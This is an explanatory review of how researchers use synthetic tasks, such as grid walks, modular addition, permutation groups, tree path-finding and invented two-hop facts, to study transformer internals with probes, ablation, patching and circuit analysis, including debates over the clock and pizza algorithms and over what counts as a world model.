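# Synthetic structured tasks as testbeds for understanding model internals, and their limits

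## What synthetic tasks are and how a network's internals are examined

In research on neural networks, a synthetic task is a problem whose data come from a rule that the experimenter wrote and knows completely. Examples are walks on a graph, board games played with random legal moves, mazes, and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Researchers give these tasks to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and study how the network arrives at its answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation.

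Synthetic tasks let researchers check a claim about what a network computes. This is not possible for most data, because nobody can write down the process that produced it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The world behind its data consists of many people with pens and paper, followed by cameras and digitisation, and no equation describes all of that. For a network that does wrap-around addition, the world is a set of pairs of numbers, and every term has an exact definition.

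The approach is older than transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 1992, Giles and colleagues sorted the hidden vectors of a recurrent network (an earlier design that reads its input one symbol at a time) into discrete states. They could then write out the network's decisions as a finite-state automaton, a small machine that moves between listed states.

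### A transformer in outline

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text, a token is a word or part of a word, but in a synthetic task it may be a move in a game or the name of a node. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has several attention heads and one feed-forward network, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

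An attention head moves information from one position to another. It uses the vector at each position to compute three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and every earlier one, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The MLP applies the same nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

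Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position, they add to it. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer L as

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the vector of the token itself and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer have added. Researchers can therefore split the final vector into contributions and study them one at a time. The contributions are not independent, though, since each layer reads what the earlier ones wrote.

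An output layer converts the final vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, over millions of sequences, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. This objective does not refer to a grid or a board. If something inside the trained network corresponds to one, that structure either helped with prediction or was already in the data.

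### A walk on nine words

Take nine unrelated words and lay them out on a grid:

```
apple    lamp     river
coat     drum     stone
bread    glass    horse
```

A walker starts somewhere and at each step moves to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, each with equal probability. The network receives only the sequence of words the walker lands on, such as "apple lamp drum coat apple lamp river stone", and has to predict the next word. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes a task of exactly this size. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) introduced the task as "graph tracing", using other graphs such as a 4-by-4 grid and a ring. Both papers score a model by the total probability it gives to all valid neighbours of the current word.

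The correct probabilities for the next word are known at every step. After "drum", lamp, coat, stone and glass each have probability one quarter; after "apple", lamp and coat each have probability one half. The latent state, or hidden condition of the process at that moment, is the walker's cell. The network receives only the word in that cell, such as "lamp", and not the cell's position, "row 1, column 2".

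One can also list the shortcuts, and work out what each would score:

- Guessing evenly among all nine words puts about 31% of the probability on valid neighbours, averaged over a long walk.
- Colour the grid like a chessboard and every step changes colour. A network that knew only which words share a colour, and guessed evenly among those of the other colour, would score about 63%.
- The walker can always turn back. A network that predicted the previous word every time would therefore score 100% from the second word on, although it would be a poor guide to where the walk really goes.
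- Whatever followed the current word last time is also a valid step, so copying it scores 100% whenever the current word has occurred before.

Park and colleagues use a version of the copying shortcut as a baseline. If a graph has n nodes and the context is l words long, they estimate the chance that a given node has already appeared as 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. With nine nodes and a context of twenty words, this is about 0.91. The formula assumes that words are drawn independently and with equal probability, but the words in a walk are not drawn this way. On this grid, for example, the walker visits the centre twice as often as a corner.

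Once the rest of the walk has fixed the layout, a network with a map of the grid could give the right probability to a step that has never occurred in the text, such as from stone to horse, which copying cannot do. Either method could score well on ordinary steps, so researchers have to test steps that have not occurred or examine the network's internals.

### Where the network comes from

Three set-ups are common, and they support different conclusions.

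In one approach, researchers train a small network from scratch on the task alone. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, train transformers with eight layers and about 25 million parameters on 18 million sequences each, including games of Othello. Their generator picks each move uniformly at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction is known exactly. They vary only the environment and keep the architecture, training and evaluation fixed, so any difference in the results comes from the environment. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a much smaller network, with two layers, one attention head per layer, and no MLPs. Because a network trained from scratch has been trained only on the task, findings about it may not carry over to a language model.

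Other researchers take a language model already trained on ordinary text and put the task in its prompt. The weights do not change, so the model can learn about the grid only from the context. Park and colleagues do this mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. They choose words with no obvious connection to one another, so that knowing what the words mean does not help the model with the grid. The experimenter knows the full rule behind the prompt, but not everything the model learned from internet text beforehand.

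The remaining option is to start from a chosen algorithm and either set the network's weights to carry it out or train the network under constraints that tie chosen components to chosen steps. Researchers can then test whether an interpretability method recovers the known algorithm, but this gives no evidence about which algorithms ordinary training would produce.

### Reading information out with probes

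A probe is a small model trained to read one property from a network's activations, the vectors the network computes as it processes an input. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. An MLP probe also has a hidden layer, so it can detect properties that the network encodes less directly.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a network represents. If the nine words keep the same places in every sequence, a linear probe will correctly name the current word's cell for almost any network, trained or not, because it only has to memorise which cell goes with each word. It would be just as accurate if the cells were shuffled before the probe was trained.

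Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure this problem. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only produce the right answers by memorising them. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. They probed ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's hidden layer improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points, and the MLP did almost as well with random labels.

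Two further controls are standard in work on synthetic tasks. One is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with its random initial weights. Such a network passes its input along in scrambled form, and Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information. Only accuracy above this baseline can be attributed to training.

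The other control is a probe on the raw input. Suppose the nine-word walk were given as directions, such as up, left, down, down. The walker's row would be the starting row plus the number of downs minus the number of ups, which a linear probe can compute directly from the input. Finding the walker's cell in the residual stream would then be no evidence that the network had learned to track it. The Othello board can't be computed with such a simple sum, because a move can flip discs several squares away, depending on the discs in between.

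### Testing whether the network uses the information

A probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the network's response to that context, and "inert" if, for example, a probe can decode it but the network does not use it. A representation is "flexibly deployable" if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change something inside the network and observe the output.

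In ablation, the crudest method, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures what the network can no longer do. Removing any component may hurt performance a little, so the experiment needs a comparison. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, which studies graph tracing, uses the removal of randomly chosen attention heads. A finer version of ablation removes only the direction a probe reads. If that direction is w, the researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which leaves everything orthogonal to w unchanged. A drop in performance is evidence that the network used the removed information. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it did not, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy or have another route to the same answer.

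Activation patching uses two runs on prompts that differ only in their last word, such as one ending in "drum lamp" and one ending in "drum glass". The researcher records an activation in the glass run, copies it into the same place in the lamp run, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the prediction shifts from apple and river towards bread and horse, the copied activation carries something the later layers use to choose the next word. Copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer is bound to shift the prediction, since the output layer has no other input. Copying one head's output, or only the part of a vector that a probe reads, is more informative.

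Researchers use these two tools to look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit runs on activations from a corrupted input. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

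Steering adds a chosen vector v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, to push the output in a predicted direction. The vector may be a probe's weights or the difference between the average activations in two conditions. With ordinary text, people often have to judge whether the output moved the right way, but with a synthetic task they can compute the correct output and compare. Brodjian and colleagues change the state of the simulator that generated the data, adjust the network's activations until a probe decodes the new state from them, and compare the network's next prediction with what the simulator produces from that state.

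Brodjian and colleagues stress that a failed edit in a steering experiment shows only that this probe gives no control; another way of writing to the same layer may still succeed. If the edit succeeds, it may have changed several features at once or worked by a path the network does not normally use. Li and colleagues observe that an edit to a transformer may have to be repeated at several layers to take full effect. This is because later layers continue to read from earlier positions in the sequence, which still hold the original facts.

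### The induction circuit

One circuit appears often in this literature. If B followed A earlier in the sequence, the circuit predicts B the next time A appears. In the walk on nine words, A might be "apple" and B "lamp".

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. When the network processes the first "lamp", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back, to "apple", and copies information about that word into the residual stream at "lamp". The vector at "lamp" now encodes both the word itself and the fact that "apple" came before it.

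Later the walk returns to "apple". An induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from the current word that matches any position marked as coming after "apple". Here that is the first "lamp", so the head attends to it and copies its identity into the residual stream at the current position. This raises the probability of "lamp" as the next word.

A single layer cannot do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* explains, B and the second A share no information at the start. An earlier layer has to write A into B's position before any head can find it there.

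The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use this to find the heads in larger models. They show the model a string of random tokens twice, so that only the repetition helps predict the next token, and look for heads that raise the probability of the correct continuation. Heads can also be scored by where they attend. With 32 random tokens repeated once, an induction head in the second half attends 31 positions back, to the token after the earlier occurrence, and a previous-token head attends one position back. Olsson and colleagues support their account of the mechanism in small networks without MLPs with ablations and an analysis of the weights, but their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

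Consecutive words in a walk on a graph are always neighbours, so every word the induction circuit recalls is a valid next step. The circuit is therefore a concrete mechanism for the copying shortcut described above, and it contains no map of the graph.

### What counts as a world model

Much of the work on synthetic tasks asks whether networks build world models, and people have meant different things by the phrase. Li and colleagues propose a definition that an experiment can test. A network f turns data X into outputs Y. The data are observations of a world W, through some observation function α. Cut the network at an internal layer, and it splits into f₁, which computes the activations Z from the data, and f₂, which computes the output from Z. The layer contains a world model M if there is a function φ from the world to M, and a function g from the activations to M, such that

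φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In the walk on nine words, W is the grid with the walker on it, α emits the word at the walker's position, M could be the walker's row and column, and g is a probe. The equation holds if the position the probe computes from the activations matches the walker's true position.

As it stands, this condition is too easy to satisfy, since one could pick any g and call its output a model. Li and colleagues therefore require φ and g to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance; g is often linear. For a messy world, they instead use functions that a person can understand, and admit that this is vague. The restriction on g matters in practice. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever causal model the researcher has in mind.

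Requiring a simple function does not rule out every trivial case, so there are further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read M off the raw data. The row and column in the nine-word example fail this test when the layout never changes. Simple statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding geography in a language model's activations does not establish that the model learned it. Physical systems raise a similar problem. By Takens's theorem, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of an n-dimensional system, up to a smooth distortion, so a network that receives such readings may have the whole state in its input.

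A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read M off the output. If the task is to report the board, for example, a representation of the board inside the network is expected and doesn't count as emergent. This sense of the word is unrelated to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

These conditions leave open whether the network uses M. Li and colleagues therefore define a "causal" world model as one whose state determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. When the researchers fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. This world model is causal but not "complete", which would require it to determine the whole output, because sentiment does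 not determine the next character. Li and colleagues think a complete world model is possible for a network that does modular addition but unlikely for ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect at most "local" world models, which hold only for some inputs. The causal sense is the most useful one for discussing synthetic tasks. It requires an internal representation from which one can recover the latent state and which the network uses in its predictions.

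Real networks satisfy the equations only approximately. Li and colleagues take an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains part of the behaviour, with rules of thumb perhaps explaining the rest, but they set no threshold for how close the fit must be. They also don't infer a world model from performance. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game. Other researchers define world models by behaviour, so two papers can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

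In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and reward, a world model is instead a forward simulator that represents the current state and predicts how each action would change it, so that the system can plan. Its designers usually supply it or build a separate module to learn it, so its location is known. Li and colleagues' definition requires less. A network that represents where the walker stands, and uses this to predict the next word, has a causal world model even if it cannot work out where the walker would be after five more steps.

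## Recovering complete algorithms for modular addition and tree paths

The strongest evidence about a network's internals is an account of its whole computation, from input tokens to output scores. Researchers have come closest to this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, a prime number. The layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. The input is two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, at the equals sign. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible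 pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on these unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called "grokking", in 2022. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues first worked out what the finished network computes.

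### Addition as rotation

The network places each number a on a circle at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. The numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle k times. The vector for a contains cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and the vector for b contains the same functions of b.

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two numbers using the school formulas for the sum of two angles. With x for the angle of a and y for the angle of b, the formulas are:

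cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Since x + y equals w_k(a + b), these are the coordinates of the point for a + b. A full turn around a circle returns to the same point, so the wrap-around needs no extra step.

Finally, the output weights compute a score for every candidate answer c:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

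The weights hold cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) as constants, so the network needs only a weighted sum to score each candidate answer c. At each frequency, the score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Take 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1 each number is worth 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. The first formula gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. The point with these coordinates lies at about 103 degrees, which is where 2 sits. The candidates then score as follows:

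| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answer. Adding a second frequency raises this margin to 1.60, because different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency. The extra frequencies matter far more with a modulus of 113, where any single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015.

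### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the vectors for the numbers had sizeable components at six, and the rest of the network used five of these. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, made up almost all of the map from the MLP's neurons to the logits. Waves in a + b explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP's activations along these directions.

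So the network contains the quantities in the formulas. To test whether it uses them, the researchers removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, and removing only those directions made it higher than the loss from a uniform guess.

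In another test, they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with formulas, each a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same. The other 79 neurons did not fit the description as well, so the account is nearly complete but still approximate.

### Why generalisation came late

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its progress during training with two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits to show how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and is measured on the training pairs to show how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

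For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and the five frequencies played no part. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network was building the algorithm alongside its memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers disappeared. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never generalised. With enough training data, accuracy on unseen pairs rose without this delay.

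The network changed gradually during grokking, even though its test performance improved suddenly. The measures of this gradual change can't be used to predict the jump, because they depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm above the "clock". The clock has to multiply a function of a by a function of b. An attention head can do this because it scales a vector taken from one input by a weight that depends on both. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with the attention weights held constant, so that the heads could only add. With a modulus of 59, these networks still learned the task perfectly.

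The alternative algorithm, named the "pizza", starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies directly opposite, towards 9 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can get the sum just by identifying the line closest to the midpoint.

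In formulas, the midpoint is

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

The second factor contains half the angle the network needs. To double it, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which also gives the same result for opposite directions. Absolute values are easy for an MLP whose neurons apply ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for c comes out at about

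|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This score is the clock algorithm's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor is zero when the inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ.

Zhong and colleagues used that weakness as a test. When they restricted a constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular distances between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4%. A network with normal attention showed no such dependence on distance. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. As the researchers gradually changed attention from constant to normal, networks switched from pizza to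 clock, and wider networks switched later.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that fitted neither description. By their strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only about 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

### One algorithm or two?

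Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the division into clock and pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the MLP's neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs. In both networks, the inputs formed the filled disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, not the ring that a true clock would produce. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

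They also explain where the disc comes from. If each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, the shape is a disc when the two waves have matching offsets and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) when the offsets are independent. They found the torus in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes a template that covers all these cases. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. With a prime modulus, the numbers can't be grouped exactly by remainder in this way, but a neuron still responds to a set of numbers on which its wave is high. Each frequency narrows down the candidates,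 and together they leave one, as in the table above. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this for prime and composite moduli.

Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared. In all the accounts, the network uses waves at a few frequencies, and their scores add up at the right answer. The accounts differ on how the network combines a and b in between. That difference matters because Zhong and colleagues' two networks behaved differently when reduced to a single circle.

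Finding a network's algorithm can depend on choosing the right transform. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied the usual Fourier transform to networks trained on modular multiplication, and found that they used all frequencies equally, with no obvious algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was the wrong transform. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When the paper's analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding exponents round a circle.

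### Three accounts of networks that multiply permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. Three teams studied small networks trained to combine rearrangements in S₅. All three used the same architecture, with one hidden layer, but reached different conclusions.

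Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general version of the clock. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, these are rotation matrices. In the algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer by a quantity that is largest for the right one. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the team could extract the product matrices from the activations almost exactly. Removing the main representation's product term raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Across 50 networks trained from different random starting weights, the choice of representations varied, but they saw the same general method throughout.

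Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, a representation by single numbers. They noticed instead that a typical neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. For example, a neuron might detect whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. If the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to place 5, the combination moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when m = n. The neuron receives one of five numbers (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) depending on m, and the negative of the corresponding number depending on n, so the two cancel when m = n. The sets of rearrangements that share a value are called cosets. Twenty-five such detectors, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

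Stander and colleagues tested the coset account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two inputs to the neurons reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should make each detector cleaner because the neuron then responds to every mismatch. The loss fell, as expected. They argue that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence also fits the coset account, because counting the cosets that two elements share gives scores that correlate with those from the matrices.

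Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each matrix only rearranges these points. As a result, the weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, because all rearrangements that move a given point to the same place produce the same value.

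Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into proofs about accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high lower bound on accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input.

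Wu and colleagues' account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, in about a third of the time. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and in many of these the researchers found departures from their account. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network, but they caution that this is weak evidence against it, since their proof may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

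They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got similar results. Passing these interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have refuted it. Ablation is similarly limited because it can show that a network depends on a set of directions without showing what the network computes with them. This is how Chughtai and colleagues could have strong ablation results and an incomplete account of the ReLU step.

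The three teams disagreed more about how to interpret their measurements than about the measurements themselves. Each found a real regularity in the weights, but two mistook it for the algorithm. They did so even though they had every possible input available, the task was mathematically well understood, and the network had only one hidden layer. Researchers studying part of a language model have none of these advantages, so their accounts require even more caution.

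### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem that, unlike arithmetic, involves search. The prompt lists the edges of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, the node at the top. The network must output the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and about 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

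Here is a smaller tree of the same kind:

```
        3
      /   \
     8     5
    / \     \
   1   6     4
       |
       2
```

The prompt gives the edges as 6→2, 3→5, 8→1, 5→4, 3→8, 8→6, then the goal 2 and the root 3. The next node should be 8, but the root's own edges don't show whether 8 or 5 leads to the goal. Working upwards from the goal is easier because each node has only one parent.

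The network does this in a fixed sequence:

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the first node of each edge into the position of the second, so that one position holds the whole edge. The goal, 2, is copied to the final position.
2. In layer 2, the head looks for the edge that ends in 2, finds 6→2, and writes 6 into the final position.
3. In layer 3, it finds 8→6 and writes 8.
4. In layer 4, it finds 3→8 and reaches the current node. The step just below it, 8, is the answer.

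Brinkmann and colleagues call the method backward chaining and the heads that perform it deduction heads. Deduction heads resemble induction heads, but retrieve the token before an earlier occurrence of a token instead of the one after it. With six layers, the network can climb at most five edges this way.

Probes supported the first step. Before layer 1, a linear probe could barely identify an edge from the position of its second node (a score of 0.11 out of 1). After layer 1, it did so perfectly. The researchers tested the climbing with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. When they swapped outputs between such trees, the network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

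For longer paths, the network also starts climbing from other nodes, at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. If the final position holds the path from B to the goal, and a comma's position holds the path from A to B, the network can join the two. The researchers replaced the activations at these positions after layer 4 with ones from another tree. This made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away and almost none at five, but it hurt performance considerably beyond that.

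As a fallback, the heads in the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This is a good guess on long paths, where the next node is usually not a dead end. The network's high accuracy therefore comes from a search algorithm up to a certain depth and from a mixture of partial searches and guesses beyond it.

The network learned from shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only lists that ran from the leaves up to the root, apart from preliminary checks of other orders. The five-edge limit depends on the network having to choose each node in a single pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that can write down intermediate steps. They can list the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it, using longer output in place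 of extra layers.

### Training on several rules at once

These studies establish that a particular trained network contains and uses an algorithm, but not that a larger network, or one trained on richer data, would learn the same one. Most of the networks above had learned a single rule. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended modular addition to sums of up to five numbers. One-layer transformers still learned the task, but the paper did not fully explain how they do it.

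In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each number is a weighted sum of earlier ones, modulo 127. Modular addition is the simplest case. A two-layer network learned ten rules when a tag in the input identified the rule for each step, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the sequence.

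Knowing the rule behind the data did not tell the researchers which rule the network would use. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the one four places back:

q_t = q_{t−1} + q_{t−2} + q_{t−3} = 2q_{t−1} − q_{t−4}

The second version needs two numbers instead of three, but it can't produce the first prediction because the sequence doesn't yet have enough earlier terms. Networks readily learned this kind of shortcut but had difficulty learning the original rule. When Chen and colleagues weighted errors on the first prediction 40 times as heavily, the networks' accuracy followed the pattern of the original rule instead.

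Gaps in the training data had a similar effect. For the tagged sequences, Chen and colleagues replaced all the numbers with random ones and checked whether the network still applied the named rule to the two most recent numbers. All four networks trained on complete sequences applied it every time. Of those trained with a tenth of the numbers hidden, half did not apply it consistently, even though nothing was hidden during the test. They failed only on modular addition, the rule that adds the previous two numbers.

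## Relation queries and graphs memorised in the weights

In modular addition and tree search, the prompt contains all the information needed to answer except the method. Other questions depend on facts the network learned during training, and answering them may require combining several of these facts. To study this, researchers train a network from scratch on invented facts, so they know which facts it has seen, in what form, and which combinations are new to it.

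Each fact is a triple of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle) or (Michelle, born in, 1964). A two-hop query chains two facts. Given "Barack, wife, born in", the network has to output 1964. The query leaves out Michelle, the "bridge" between the two facts, and the network must answer in one pass without first outputting her name. In the experiments, the names are arbitrary tokens, so the network can't use general knowledge about people.

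### New combinations of known facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated a random graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the head of 20 facts, for 40,000 in total. They trained the network on every fact individually and on two-hop examples, which combined facts from only 95% of the total. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only individually.

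After about 14,000 steps, an eight-layer transformer answered more than 99% of its training examples correctly, but at most 9.2% of new queries that combined non-isolated facts. Its accuracy on these queries approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training, another case of grokking. On queries that combined isolated facts, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts determined how soon the network generalised. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. A higher ratio also means more data, so Wang and colleagues held the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities. Larger datasets did not change the lag between fitting the training data and generalising.

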